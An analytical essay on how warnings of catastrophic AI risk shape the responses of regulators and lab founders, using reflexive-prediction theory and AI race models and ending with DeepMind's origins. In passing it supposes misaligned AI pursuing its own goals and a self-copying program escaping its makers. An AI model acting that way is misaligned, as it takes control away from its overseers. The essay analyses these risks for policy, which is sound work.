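# Warnings of catastrophic AI risk and how regulators and AI companies respond to them

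## How can the effect of a risk forecast depend on who reads it?

Researchers, officials and company heads have warned for years that artificial intelligence (AI) could cause a catastrophe, up to human extinction. After reading a warning that somebody may soon build a superintelligence, an AI far more capable than the best humans in nearly every field, a minister may set up a body to test the most advanced systems. An entrepreneur who reads the same warning may instead start a company, having decided that careful people should build it first.

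A risk warning is a public or private forecast that AI could cause a catastrophe. Whether it makes the catastrophe less likely depends a good deal on who reads it and what that person can do next. A government minister may respond differently from an entrepreneur. Several governments now run safety institutes, public bodies that test advanced AI models and study their risks, and some have passed laws. Some technologists have responded by founding frontier labs, the companies that train the most capable models of their time.

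### Forecasts that change their own odds

In *The Self-Fulfilling Prophecy*, the sociologist Merton (1948) argued that predictions can alter human affairs because people act on what they expect, whereas predicting the return of Halley's comet has no effect on the comet. He defined a self-fulfilling prophecy as a false picture of a situation that leads people to behave in a new way, which then makes the picture true. In an example he invented, a rumour that a solvent bank is insolvent comes true because depositors rush to withdraw their money. Another of his examples is closer to AI. Two nations believe that war between them is inevitable, each answers the other's "offensive" moves with "defensive" ones, and the growing stockpiles help to bring the war on.

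Merton mentioned the opposite case, which he called the "suicidal prophecy", only in a footnote. *Self-defeating and self-fulfilling reactivity* (Harel, 2026) quotes the stock example from a 1963 paper by the philosopher Roger Buck. An agricultural economist predicts a glut of wheat and a sharp fall in its price. The growers believe the forecast and switch so much land to other uses that the glut never happens.

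Philosophers call both kinds of forecast reflexive. Their older definitions required that publishing the forecast actually flip the outcome. Kopec (2011), in *A More Fulfilling (and Frustrating) Take on Reflexive Predictions*, thought this too strict for anything that involves chance. He imagined an election in which Smith leads Jones by nine votes and ten undecided voters will each toss a coin. Smith loses only if all ten coins favor Jones, so his chance of winning is above 99.9 percent. Then an analyst announces on television that Jones will win, and 18 people who had meant to stay home vote for Jones. The odds reverse almost exactly, but Smith could still win, so under the strict definition the announcement had no reflexive effect.

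Kopec defined the effect in terms of probabilities. If O is the predicted event and D is the publication of the forecast, the forecast is reflexive when P(O | D) differs from P(O | not D). It is self-fulfilling if publication raises the chance of O and self-defeating (Kopec's word is "self-frustrating") if publication lowers it. This definition omits Merton's condition that the original picture be false, which is convenient with AI because one can ask how a warning changes the odds without first settling whether it was right.

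Harel adds that a prediction is reflexive only in relation to particular agents who react to it. The wheat forecast defeats itself because growers read it and can plant something else. If only wheat traders had read it, they might have sold at once, and the price would have dropped as predicted.

### What a catastrophe that never comes can prove

Most risk warnings are conditional, in that they forecast a catastrophe, or a serious chance of one, unless people act. Jaan Tallinn, an investor in the frontier lab Anthropic, gave a warning of this kind in December 2026. The News International's *Anthropic investor Jaan Tallinn warns AI could threaten humanity* (2026) summarised it as a warning that humanity could face extinction within five years unless AI remains subject to human oversight. If people do keep AI under oversight and nothing terrible happens, Tallinn's forecast has not failed, because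 it was about what could happen without that oversight.

*Save 2050* (2026), a proposal for a planet-wide prediction platform, recommends wording forecasts as "if no action is taken, then ..." rather than as flat assertions. Readers who are told that catastrophe is certain may panic or give up, which makes it more likely. If they respond well and prevent it, the flat forecast turns out to be wrong, and after a few such apparent failures they stop trusting the forecaster.

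Kopec worked out how reflexivity affects evidence. The usual test of a theory is a likelihood ratio, which is the probability of an observation if the theory is true divided by its probability if the theory is false. A ratio near one means the observation is almost no evidence either way. Suppose, with invented numbers, that a pessimistic theory puts the chance of an AI catastrophe at 40 percent if nobody acts, and a sceptical theory puts it at 2 percent. If nobody acts and decades pass without a catastrophe, the ratio is 0.60 to 0.98, or about 0.61, which is some evidence against the pessimistic theory. But if the warning leads to precautions that would cut the chance to 4 percent on the pessimistic theory and 1 percent on the sceptical one, the ratio is 0.96 to 0.99, or about 0.97, and the same decades without a catastrophe are almost no evidence against the pessimistic theory.

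When people heed a warning and no catastrophe follows, that outcome doesn't show whether the warning was right. The precautions may have worked, but someone who raised a false alarm can also point to them and take credit for averting a disaster that was never coming. Judging the warning requires evidence about whether readers believed it, what they then did, and whether their actions would have blocked the danger it described.

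Harel considers judgements about what would have happened without a forecast speculative. He prefers to compare a theory's predictions from before people began to react with its predictions of the same quantity afterwards. This works for wheat prices, which can be compared from year to year, but not for human extinction, which has no earlier instances. Smaller accidents and laboratory tests of AI models can stand in for part of the missing record, but assessing a warning's effect still requires a judgement about what would have happened without it.

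### Three claims inside one warning

A typical risk warning combines three claims about advanced AI: people can build it, perhaps soon; whoever owns it will gain an enormous advantage over everyone else; and its builders may lose control of it. Readers judge these claims separately because none of them implies another.

One reader might accept only the claim about feasibility. She expects artificial general intelligence (AGI), an AI that can do about any intellectual task a person can, within ten years. But she also expects a dozen companies to sell it at similar prices, so that no owner gains much of an edge, and she trusts engineers to keep it under control. Another reader might accept only the claim about power. He agrees that a superintelligence would, almost by definition, make its owner supreme, but he thinks it will obey its owner and that nobody now alive will see one. Accepting only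 the claim about loss of control is equally coherent, because a self-copying program could escape its makers and do great damage without being anywhere near superintelligent or ever having been of much use to its owner.

The claim that AI will bring power is also in tension with the claim that people could lose control of it, because an AI gives its owner an advantage only as long as it does what the owner wants. A reader who takes in the claims about feasibility and power, but not the one about control, learns of an advantage worth seeking and of the danger that somebody else will get it first. If the reader also takes in the claim about control, getting there first may seem just as bad. The forecast's effect therefore depends heavily on the claim about control, which is the hardest of the three to convey. In *How to make the best of the most important century?*, published on Cold Takes,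 Holden Karnofsky wrote that many people find the risk of misaligned AI, meaning AI that pursues objectives of its own, particularly hard to take seriously, partly because it sounds like science fiction.

Even specialists disagree about how likely AI is to cause a catastrophe. Karnofsky cites an informal survey sent to about 117 people working on long-term AI risk. Respondents estimated the chance that the future will be drastically worse because AI systems do not do what their makers intended. Some put it below 5 percent, others above 95 percent, and the rest were spread out in between. Ministers and investors have less to go on, and there is no reason to expect them to agree more.

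Readers who accept all three claims can still disagree about what to do. The minister and the entrepreneur might believe the same things about the technology and differ only on whether anyone can stop it. That question belongs with the models of racing.

### Attention hazard

A warning can also do harm through readers it doesn't persuade. In *Information Hazards*, Bostrom (2011) catalogued the ways that spreading true information can cause damage. Some of this information is detailed data, such as the genetic sequence of a lethal pathogen. Some is only an idea, such as using fission to make a bomb, which may be all a capable developer needs. Bostrom also defined an attention hazard, a rise in risk from "the mere drawing of attention" to especially potent ideas, which arises even when the ideas and data are already published.

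Someone who wants to do harm must search through countless possible methods for those worth the effort. If a country's experts talk constantly about defending against viruses, they show an enemy where to look. Bostrom therefore thinks it is a mistake to assume that further discussion of a public idea is harmless. Suppressing an idea can also backfire, he noted, because an adversary who notices may infer that the idea is valuable. He acknowledged that studying threats to human survival might do more harm than good, though he preferred to believe the opposite.

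Bostrom's concept has to be broadened somewhat to cover AI. His examples mostly involve an enemy, whereas a founder who hurries to build AGI usually means no harm. His definition also covers only true information, and a risk warning may be wrong. But a warning that is wrong about loss of control may still be right about the technology's feasibility and power, which an ambitious reader can use to decide where to put money and talent. In the AI case, then, an attention hazard is harm that comes from drawing attention to a dangerous idea, even one already known, whatever the reader intends.

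A reader can change the odds of a forecast coming true without believing it. Harel describes newspaper editors who report a scientist's prediction because the topic is fashionable, with no view on whether it is true. He excludes them from his account because they do not react to the prediction's content. Kopec's definition includes them because publication still changed the odds. This wider definition is more useful for AI. An investor who buys into a lab because everybody is talking about superintelligence has slightly changed the odds, even if he thinks the talk of extinction is nonsense.

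### What counts as mitigation and as racing

Mitigation is action meant to lower the risk, such as testing, regulation, safety research or delay. It does not have to slow AI development. For example, after a round of extinction warnings, *U.K.'s AI lead calls for countries to ‘harden and build defenses’* (Ahmed, 2026) reported that Britain's AI minister, Kanishka Narayan, had urged countries to "harden and build defenses". Racing is building AI sooner or less carefully in order to stay ahead of rivals.

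Haste in the name of safety is hard to classify. Karnofsky distinguished a "caution" frame, in which the worst outcomes come from building AI too fast, from a "competition" frame, in which the main question is who builds it first. He conceded that someone in the caution frame might still favour speed now, so that one country gains a lead long enough to take its time later. Such haste counts as racing because it means building sooner to stay ahead, and the hope of taking more time later counts as a motive. Safety research at the same company counts as mitigation. These labels don't determine the effect, since a regulation can backfire and a race might leave the more careful builder in front. The same person can also use both frames. Karnofsky feared that people would overrate competition but gave serious weight to both frames, and he was working at Anthropic by the time of the interview in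 80,000 Hours' *Holden Karnofsky on dozens of opportunities to make AI safer*.

### The audiences and what each can do

Plenty of readers do nothing at all about a risk warning. Those who do act have different means.

| Audience | Mitigation open to it | Racing open to it |
|---|---|---|
| Regulators and ministers | Test models, require incident reports, restrict or delay development | Subsidise domestic labs, loosen rules to keep up |
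| Lab founders and staff | Do safety research, hold back a model, resign and speak out | Found a new lab, cut testing short |
| Investors | Pay for safety work, attach conditions to money | Fund whichever lab looks likely to win |
| The public | Vote and campaign for rules, boycott products | Support leaders who promise to win the race |
| Rival states | Agree on shared limits, exchange information on incidents | Start a national programme, copy or steal foreign models |

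Some of these audiences affect the outcome more than others. *Price as Focal Point*, a 2026 paper on prediction markets, explains that the feedback from forecast to outcome is strongest in finance, because the traders who watch the signal also largely determine the result. By the same reasoning, people at frontier labs have the most influence per person, because they build the systems the warnings are about, while members of the public act mainly through other people.

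Governments have fewer direct ways to control the technology, but they can use them quickly. On 29 November 2026 Britain's AI Security Institute (2026) sent Prime Minister Andy Burnham a letter about the growing risks. The institute wrote that current safety methods have "significant limitations" and that there is no reliable proof they will work on more powerful systems, as The Straits Times' *Britain’s Burnham warns AI could outpace human control, calls for global action* (2026) reported. Burnham had the letter published the next day. In *We need to draw a line in the sand*, the Prime Minister's Office (2026) set out his plans for a cabinet committee on AI that he would chair, and for a push for international agreement on four guardrails during Britain's presidency of the G20 group of large economies. Most of this is mitigation, although the committee is also supposed to "unlock the opportunities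 of AI". It is hard to say how much of this response the letter caused, because Burnham had also spoken to the heads of Anthropic and Google DeepMind that weekend, and a recent attack on Britain's work and pensions ministry looked to him like the work of AI tools. Two days later Narayan suggested that he too worried about human extinction, as Lynch (2026) reported in *AI minister says he’s worried about risk of human extinction*.

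People inside AI labs can both read risk forecasts and make them. A departing safety researcher at Anthropic put the chance that AI "could kill all humans" within ten years at more than 10 percent, according to Tom's Hardware's *More than 10% chance AI 'could kill all humans'*. According to MPR News' *St. Thomas AI ethics expert* (2026), the chief executives of leading American AI companies called for a global slowdown in September 2026, after two researchers had warned of the end of humanity. This sequence alone does not prove that the warning influenced them, and a call for everyone to slow down does not commit any single company to doing so. Investors can also issue warnings. Tallinn, who holds a stake in a frontier lab, warns of extinction.

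People who issue warnings have less control over rival states than over any other audience. Burnham could choose what to do with a private letter, but once he published it, every foreign government could read it too. One government might take it as an invitation to negotiate, while another might mainly notice that Britain now expects machines that improve themselves, and decide to get them first.

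## Why would one reader regulate and another build faster?

A minister and an entrepreneur who both accept a warning's claims about feasibility, power and loss of control can still have good reason to do opposite things. The minister has no engineers or data centres, so she can't build a safer superintelligence herself. She can regulate the companies that do have them, or leave those companies alone, perhaps because she expects rules at home to push the work abroad.

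The entrepreneur can't order anyone to stop, and if he stays out, the people who worry him will carry on without him. He has a reason to enter if he believes that he can build the technology, that somebody else will build it if he doesn't, that the others will be careless with it, and that he would be more careful. If he thought people could still stop the technology, he would do better to campaign against it, and if he trusted the others, he could let them build it. Sam Altman reasoned along these lines in emails to Elon Musk in 2015, before they founded OpenAI.

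### A founder's arithmetic

Some invented numbers show when this reasoning holds up. Suppose that if rivals build superintelligence alone, the chance of catastrophe is 20 percent. A careful founder who enters has a 30 percent chance of finishing first, and if he does, the chance of catastrophe is only 10 percent. The other 70 percent of the time a rival still wins. But the rivals now have one more competitor to worry about and may test less, so their risk moves from 20 percent to some new value, r. The total risk after entry is

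0.3 × 10% + 0.7 × r = 3% + 0.7r.

Entry helps only if this total is below 20 percent, so r must stay below about 24.3 percent. If the rivals' risk rises to 22 percent, the total is 18.4 percent and the founder has made the world slightly safer. If it rises to 26 percent, the total is 21.2 percent and he should have stayed out. The rivals' risk depends on how they behave under pressure, and it is hard to see how a founder could predict it precisely enough to tell these two cases apart, which differ by four percentage points.

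The calculation also assumes that the rivals are certain to build. If they might give up, run out of money or be banned, the risk without the founder is below 20 percent, whereas if he enters, somebody almost certainly finishes. Even if his entry did not affect how careful the rivals are, the total risk would be 17 percent, so he would have to be at least 85 percent sure that they would have built it anyway for entering not to raise the risk. If his entry pushes their risk to 22 percent, he has to be 92 percent sure.

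A minister can do the same calculation for a new rule. If the founder has entered and the total risk is 18.4 percent, a rule that applies to every lab and cuts each one's risk by a quarter lowers the total to 13.8 percent. A rule that binds only the careful lab, because the others are outside her country, might cut that lab's risk from 10 percent to 8 percent but also cut its chance of winning from 30 percent to 10 percent. The total would then rise to 20.6 percent. Her decision may therefore depend more on how many AI labs she can regulate than on how dangerous she thinks AI is.

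### When several founders trust themselves

The 10 percent is the founder's estimate of his own risk. Suppose the true figure is 18 percent and the rivals' risk rises to 22 percent. He expects to lower the total risk to 18.4 percent but raises it to 20.8 percent.

A second founder then reads the warning and sees this more dangerous field. Like the first, he gives himself a 30 percent chance of winning and a 10 percent risk, and expects to raise everyone else's risk by a tenth. He calculates that he will lower the total risk from 20.8 percent to 19.0. But his true figure is also 18 percent, so the total rises to 21.4. A third founder makes the same mistake and raises it to 21.9. Each founder's case for entering looks slightly stronger than the previous one's, because the field he hopes to make safer has become more dangerous. If all three had really been at 10 percent, their entries would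 have lowered the total to 16.2 percent.

Overconfidence doesn't have to be common for this to happen. If the rivals' risk is 22 percent, entering makes sense only for a founder whose own risk is below about 15.3 percent. People who correctly estimate their risk at 18 percent stay out, while people who wrongly estimate it at 10 percent enter, so the founders who enter are disproportionately those who underestimated their own risk. *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race* (Rendall, Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung, 2026) describes a related problem, the "unilateralist's curse": when any one of many actors can go ahead alone, the least cautious determines the outcome for all. The paper cites a 2020 study that found 72 AGI research programmes in 37 countries, and the people behind several of these dismissed safety concerns.

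### How competition sets the level of care

In a much-cited model of an AI race, a team's level of care depends on the competition, whereas the example treats the founder's as a personal trait. In *Racing to the Precipice*, Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman (2013) imagined n teams trying to build the first AI, which they assumed would be extremely powerful. Each team has a capability c, a random number between 0 and μ, and chooses a safety level s between 0 (no precautions) and 1 (complete safety). Precautions slow a team down, so its score is c − s, and the team with the highest score wins. The winner's AI works as intended with probability s and otherwise causes a disaster.

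A safe win is worth 1 to a team and a disaster is worth 0. If another team wins safely, the first team gets 1 − e, where e is the level of enmity. At e = 0 a team doesn't mind who wins, and at e = 1 it considers a rival's safe win no better than a disaster. The number μ measures how much skill matters compared with skipping precautions. At μ = 2, the gap between the most and least capable teams possible is twice what any team can gain by abandoning all its precautions.

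Armstrong and colleagues then looked for the Nash equilibrium, a set of choices in which no team can gain by changing only its own choice. The equilibrium depends on what the teams know about each other.

Suppose first that no team knows any team's capability, including its own. They all choose the same safety level, s, and each wins with probability 1/n. If one team reduces its safety by a small amount ε, its chance of winning rises by ε/μ. Winning, rather than seeing a rival win at the same safety level, is worth s × e to the team. But the reduction also adds a risk of ε in the 1/n of cases that the team would have won anyway. The gain and loss balance at s = μ/(en), or at complete safety if that exceeds 1, so teams take fewer precautions when there are more of them or when enmity is higher.

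If each team knows only its own capability x, it chooses a safety level of x/(en − e + 1), again up to a maximum of 1. Strong teams can take more precautions and still compete, while weak teams take more risk to improve their chances of winning.

If every capability is public, the leader's safety level depends on its margin over the runner-up, Δ. To overtake a leader with safety level s, the runner-up would have to drop to s − Δ, and its payoff would also be s − Δ. If it lets the leader win, it gets (1 − e)s. The runner-up therefore doesn't try to overtake as long as s is no higher than Δ/e. The leader sets s at Δ/e, so it takes almost no precautions when it is barely ahead.

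Their formulas give the following chances of disaster in some small cases.

| What each team knows | Two teams, μ = 2, e = 1 | Three teams, μ = 2, e = 1 | Two teams, μ = 1, e = 0.5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| No capabilities at all | 0% | 33% | 0% |
| Only its own capability | 33% | 50% | 56% |
| Everyone's capability | 42% | 53% | 42% |

Armstrong and colleagues concluded that information about capabilities can be hazardous, and that it is always safest when teams don't know even their own. At full enmity between teams, making capabilities public is also more dangerous than keeping them private once skill matters enough. Public information is dangerous when the top two teams are close, which happens fairly often, whereas private information is dangerous when a weak team wins, which can happen only if all the others are weak too. When enmity is lower and skill matters less, public information can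 be safer than private information.

The number of teams matters more to a would-be founder. Going from two teams to three raises the risk in every row of the table, even though the new team is no more reckless than the others. There are exceptions outside the table. For example, when teams know only their own capability, skill matters a great deal (μ = 10) and enmity is at its maximum, a third team lowers the risk from 1.3 percent to 0.7 percent because the winner is less likely to be weak.

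The model assumes that no team is more careful by nature than another, which is unrealistic because some people do worry more about safety than others. Still, it exposes a weakness in the founder's reasoning. His 10 percent estimate assumed he would have enough time, but how much time he gets depends heavily on his rivals. He also probably starts behind, and in the model, when teams know only their own capability, those with low capability take the biggest risks.

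### What luck changes

In the Armstrong model the highest score wins for certain. Emery-Xu, Park and Trager (2023), in *Uncertainty, Information, and Risk in International Technology Races*, allowed for luck. Two states choose their safety levels much as before, and a state's performance k is again its capability minus its safety. But the probability that state 1 wins is now

exp(m·k₁) / [exp(m·k₁) + exp(m·k₂)].

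The number m, the decisiveness of the race, sets how much a performance lead improves the chance of winning. When m is 0, both competitors are equally likely to win. A competitor with a performance lead of 0.2 wins about 55 percent of the time when m is 1 and about 88 percent of the time when m is 10. As m grows without limit, the result approaches the Armstrong model, in which the better performer always wins.

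Races are generally more dangerous when they are more decisive, meaning that luck matters less, because cutting a corner then adds more to the chance of winning. Decisiveness also affects whether public information makes a race safer. States that can see each other's capabilities may find that they are closely matched and drop their precautions, or that they are far apart and compete less. Emery-Xu and colleagues found that the danger from close contests outweighs the benefit only in highly decisive races. In a simulation with enmity at 0.9 and μ at 1.44, public information was riskier than private information when decisiveness (m) was above roughly 6, and safer below that. Complete ignorance was still at least as safe as private information.

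They illustrate this with the missile race of the 1950s. In 1957 the Soviet leader Nikita Khrushchev boasted that his factories were turning out missiles "like sausages", hoping the Americans would think they were hopelessly behind and back down. The US Air Force believed it was behind, and because nobody could check the boast, the United States built faster, which produced the race Khrushchev had hoped to avoid. When the United States learned the truth in 1961, it had 40 intercontinental missiles and the Soviet Union had 4. By 1965 the United States had more than 1,000.

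The atomic bomb is an example of rising decisiveness. In 1939 and 1940, estimates of the uranium needed for a bomb ranged from one pound to 44 tons, and scientists on all sides were still publishing important results. By 1942 the American and British governments thought they knew roughly what a bomb required, and they spent heavily on it. Albert Einstein had supported building the bomb first because he believed Germany could succeed. He later said that if he had known the Germans would fail, "I would have done nothing for the bomb." Emery-Xu and colleagues add, citing Daniel Ellsberg, that the Manhattan Project kept taking unnecessary risks after it became apparent that Germany would lose the war.

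In the founder's calculation, only the winner's carelessness can cause a catastrophe. Entry looks worse in an extension by Emery-Xu and colleagues, where the loser's carelessness can cause one too, since real technology races involve many risky tests along the way. Each state then benefits less from its own precautions and takes fewer of them. An AI founder who never wins may still release several dangerous models while trying.

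### From information about rivals to information about danger

In both models, every player already knows that the technology is dangerous, and what varies is their knowledge of capabilities. The finding that public information can make a race deadlier therefore doesn't show that publishing a risk warning does. The models also don't explain why anyone enters a race. Emery-Xu and colleagues acknowledge that they took entry as given, and that staying out may be the best choice for many states.

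Some of the reasoning carries over, because the claims in a typical warning correspond to different quantities in the models. The claim that superintelligence is feasible soon makes the race look more decisive, which encourages corner-cutting. Emery-Xu and colleagues cautioned against unfounded hype for this reason. Their example from 2023 was excitement about language models, when surveyed experts thought human-level AI was decades away. Rendall and colleagues report that many now expect it within ten years, so a reader in 2026 has more reason to believe the forecast and the same temptation to hurry. The claim that superintelligence will make its owner supreme raises enmity, meaning how much it hurts to lose. The claim about loss of control works in the other direction. When Emery-Xu and colleagues let states differ in how bad they consider a disaster, the race became safer, or at least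 no more dangerous, as the states' average rating of its severity rose.

A more recent model focuses on the harm from losing control of AI. *Are we Doomed to an AI Race?* (Roussel, Lauwaert and colleagues, 2026) models two states that each choose between racing, which carries a 15 percent chance of catastrophe if the racer wins, and pausing, here meaning slower and completely safe development. A safe victory is worth 1. If the rival wins safely, a state gets 1 − W, where W is the winner's advantage and corresponds to enmity in the Armstrong model. In a catastrophe, both states lose C. In the Armstrong model, no outcome is worse than a rival's victory at full enmity, but here C can be far larger than anything a state could win.

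For two equally capable states, with the winner's advantage at its maximum (W = 1) and fairly little uncertainty about the technology (σ = 0.1), the paper's formulas give two thresholds for C, which measures how bad a catastrophe would be relative to how good victory would be. If C is below about 1.6, each state races even if the other pauses. If C is above about 8.9, each pauses whatever the other does. In between, each pauses only if it expects the other to. A warning that convinces both governments that a catastrophe would be three times as bad as victory would be good (C = 3) therefore doesn't end the race, but it does make an agreement to pause worth having.

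The thresholds rise and fall with the winner's advantage, W. If W is 0.7 instead of 1, they fall to about 0.8 and 5.9. Suppose two governments start with W at 0.7 and C at 1, where an agreement is possible. After reading a frightening report, they conclude that a catastrophe would be 50% worse than they had thought, which raises C to 1.5, and that the winner will take everything, which raises W to 1. C is now below the lower threshold, which has risen to 1.6, so both governments race instead of agreeing to stop, even though they fear the technology more than before.

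Roussel and colleagues are more hopeful. They argue that expert warnings since 2023, opinion polls, and the government action that followed show that the perceived harm from losing control is rising, and that a moratorium may be closer to states' self-interest than most people assume. Two of them work at the Future of Life Institute, which campaigns for a ban on developing superintelligence until scientists agree that it is safe. Their conclusion depends on the other quantities staying the same, and their evidence doesn't show that. New safety institutes and polls about extinction are signs that people fear AI more, but they give little evidence of how much those people now think a rival would gain by winning.

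Roussel and colleagues also give both states the same C and leave differing beliefs to future work, although warnings tend to produce such differences. Their formulas allow a rough test with equal capabilities, W = 1 and σ = 0.1. If an alarmed state sets C at 10 and an unimpressed one sets it at 1, the alarmed state pauses, while the other races and wins about 82 percent of the time. The chance of catastrophe is then about 12 percent, compared with 15 percent if both had raced, so caution on one side still helps a little in this model.

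### Is it rational to race?

Most published arguments about racing concern states, usually the United States and China. In 2024, a US congressional commission recommended a "Manhattan Project-like" programme for AGI. *Against racing to AGI* (Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum, 2025) sets out the assumptions behind such proposals before arguing against them. The assumptions are that very powerful AI is feasible soon, that whoever controls it first gains a decisive strategic advantage (enough power to dominate everyone else), that a country's security depends on who that is, and that some rival is already racing or soon will be.

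On these assumptions, the race is a prisoner's dilemma. In Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum's illustrative numbers, each side gets 3 if neither races and 2 if both do, but if only one races, it gets 4 and the other gets 0. Each side does better by racing, whatever the other does, even though both would do better if neither raced than if both did.

They then cut the value of a mutual race from 2 to 1, because racing makes several catastrophes more likely, including nuclear war and misuse by whoever controls the AI. They also cut the value of racing alone from 4 to 3. A decisive advantage may be hard to get, because rivals can steal the leader's model or stay just behind it. And they raise the value of mutual restraint from 3 to 5, because cooperation on safety has benefits of its own. The result is a trust dilemma, also known as a stag hunt, in which each side prefers to hold back if it expects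 the other to do so.

Only the last of these revisions, the higher value of cooperation, gives either side a positive reason to stop racing. Making a mutual race worse leaves the game a prisoner's dilemma, since 1 is still better than 0. Even after the prize for racing alone drops to 3, racing is never worse than holding back. Someone who doubts that rivals could reach an agreement and verify it can therefore accept much of what Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum say about the dangers and keep racing.

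*The Manhattan Trap* (Katzke and Futerman, 2024) argues that the assumptions used to justify a race to superintelligence are reasons not to race. If superintelligence would give its first owner decisive military power, rivals have every reason to sabotage or bomb the project before it succeeds. They would hold back only if they didn't understand what superintelligence means, didn't know about the project, or thought they might win. If they don't understand it, there is nobody to race against. Secrecy is implausible because the project needs enormous data centres. If rivals think they might win, the race is close and leaves no margin for safety. Decisive power also requires a sudden leap in ability, because a gradual one would let others keep up, and a sudden leap gives engineers the least time to develop methods of control. Even if the superintelligence were controlled, the few people operating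 it could be able to overthrow their own government.

Katzke and Futerman discuss a calculation much like the founder's, but made by a state. In it, the United States puts the risk of losing control at 10 percent if it builds superintelligence. If it doesn't, it sees a 20 percent chance that China will, which would lead to either loss of control or Chinese dominance. It considers those outcomes equally bad, so it builds. Unlike the founder's calculation, this one counts being dominated as a catastrophe, and it leaves out how China would react to an American project. People who consider extinction far worse than foreign rule will reject the calculation. The physicist Arthur Compton took that position about the first atomic test, saying that slavery under the Nazis would be better than a chance of ending mankind.

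Much then depends on how much trust restraint requires. Katzke and Futerman illustrate their trust dilemma with payoffs of 10 for mutual restraint, 2 for racing alone, 1 for a mutual race and 0 for holding back alone. With those numbers, a state should hold back if it sees more than an 11 percent chance that the other will too, so inspections could miss many violations and still provide enough assurance. With the final numbers in Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum, the required chance is one in three. In the prisoner's dilemma they started from, no amount of trust is enough. All these payoffs are invented, and Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum tell readers to attach little weight to anything but their order, so the models can't show how good inspections would have to be.

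Katzke and Futerman are optimistic about inspections partly because they expect a superintelligence project to look different from ordinary civilian AI. That expectation is harder to accept when the companies that sell AI to the public are also trying to build superintelligence. States can at least try to sign a treaty and inspect each other's data centres, but a start-up founder has no such way to bind rivals. A start-up is also unlikely to provoke a war, at least until it is close to succeeding. The arguments about lost control and concentrated power apply to companies almost unchanged, but the proposed way out of the dilemma is mostly open to governments.

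Rendall and colleagues name three dangers for a country that races to develop AI: a rival might overtake it, it might provoke a war, and everyone might lose control of the AI. They concede that policymakers who dismiss superintelligence as science fiction are less likely to start a preventive war over it. Warnings that persuade a government that superintelligence is real could therefore make it more careful with its own AI but also more willing to attack another country's.

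### The best reply for racing

The objection critics find hardest to answer is that the rival may race regardless. Most of the danger then exists whatever one does, and holding back mainly ensures that somebody else wins. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum decline to say whether one should race against an opponent who is certain to race. Racing against a racer is the better choice in every version of their payoffs, though they note that the numbers might change if extinction is much worse than defeat. They answer that no opponent is certain to race and that racing makes the opponent more likely to join in, so they are questioning the founder's 92 percent. They warn that believing in a race could become a self-fulfilling prophecy.

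Leopold Aschenbrenner, a former OpenAI researcher, offered a more constructive defence in 2024. He argued that a country with a "healthy lead" can use part of it to work on safety when the danger arrives, and can negotiate an international safety regime from a position of strength. Rendall and colleagues doubt that China would do nothing in the meantime, or that it would accept the terms afterwards. They also point out that a government will only use its lead this way if it wants safety, and that the Trump administration has shown little concern about whether a superintelligence would do what its makers intend.

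The Armstrong model partly supports the argument about leads. When capabilities are public and enmity is total, the leader's safety level equals its margin over the runner-up. A leader ahead by 0.8 builds with 80 percent safety. If a well-meaning newcomer arrives 0.3 behind, the leader's safety drops to 30 percent, so the newcomer makes the outcome much less safe without taking the lead. If the newcomer leaps 0.8 ahead of the field, it can build with 80 percent safety. So the argument is strongest for a lab or country that is already well ahead. A founder who reads a warning and starts a company has to catch up first, and while the company is close to the leader, both are under pressure to cut back on safety.

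He could also help without winning, by discovering safety methods that his rivals adopt. In the arithmetic above, this would push r below 20 percent. His entry would then lower the total risk even if he always lost, provided the rivals were going to build anyway. Rendall and colleagues see good prospects for such sharing, because no state benefits when a rival loses control of its AI. During the Cold War, the United States told the Soviet Union about permissive action links, devices that prevent unauthorised use of nuclear weapons.

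This justifies building only if safety researchers need a frontier model of their own. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum accept that more capable models may be better to study and may even help with the research. But if racing doubles the speed of development, researchers have half as long to study each generation of models before the next one replaces it. Tests that reveal a danger are of little use if competition keeps the lab from stopping. If researchers can do the work with access to somebody else's models, the founder could fund it without adding another competitor to the race.

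## Did early warnings lead to the founding of DeepMind, OpenAI and Anthropic?

The founders of DeepMind, OpenAI and Anthropic knew the warnings about superintelligence well, and some had published their own before they started building. It is harder to establish how much the warnings influenced them. Emails, slides and blog posts from the time document some of the steps that led to the companies. Other steps are known only from what people recalled years later, often when they had a reputation to protect or a lawsuit to win, and a few are inferred from who met whom and when. Even a dated email in which a founder mentions the danger shows only that he had it in mind, not whether somebody would have built the company anyway.

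### DeepMind

Shane Legg, who founded DeepMind with Demis Hassabis and Mustafa Suleyman in 2010, came to the subject through a hopeful forecast. While working as a software engineer, he read *The Age of Spiritual Machines*, by the inventor Ray Kurzweil, which predicted that computers would overtake human intelligence within a few decades. Legg concluded that there was a 50 percent chance of human-level AI by 2028, and in 2003 he returned to university for a doctorate. This account is his own recollection, given to TIME in 2023, but he had stated the same odds in a 2011 interview on the forum LessWrong.

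By the end of his doctorate, Legg was also writing about AI's dangers. His thesis, *Machine super intelligence* (2008), is mostly a mathematical study of ideal agents that learn to do well in unknown environments. In its closing lines, he wrote that a superintelligent machine would come close to absolute power, and that careful preparation might avert disaster and even bring great prosperity. He also won a $10,000 prize from the Canadian Singularity Institute for Artificial Intelligence, according to The Lecture List (2009).

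The American Singularity Institute, now the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), was the best-known source of warnings about superintelligence in those years. Eliezer Yudkowsky helped found it in 2000 to build a superintelligence, which he assumed would be benevolent. Yudkowsky and Soares (2025) write in *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* that he realised in 2001 that a superintelligence might not be friendly, and in 2003 that making it friendly would be hard.

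Legg disagreed with the institute about how to make AGI safe. In an August 2009 blog post, excerpted in the LessWrong post *2009 Shane Legg funding safe AGI*, he wrote that the institute seemed to regard AGI as so dangerous that only one centrally coordinated project, aiming at a provably correct design, could make it safe. He thought that "betting on one horse" was almost certain to fail. He wanted something like a venture capital firm that would back several promising teams and drop the ones that stalled. General ideas about safety would develop in the background, and once a team made serious progress, the focus would turn to making its design as safe as possible.

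This post is the best evidence that a warning shaped DeepMind. Legg wrote it about a year before the company existed, so he did not yet have a company to defend. It shows that he had absorbed the institute's warning and responded with a plan to fund teams building AI. The plan leaves the most important safety work until a team is close to success, which is when the models of racing predict the strongest pressure to skip it. Legg does not seem to have expected the funded teams to face equally strong outside competitors.

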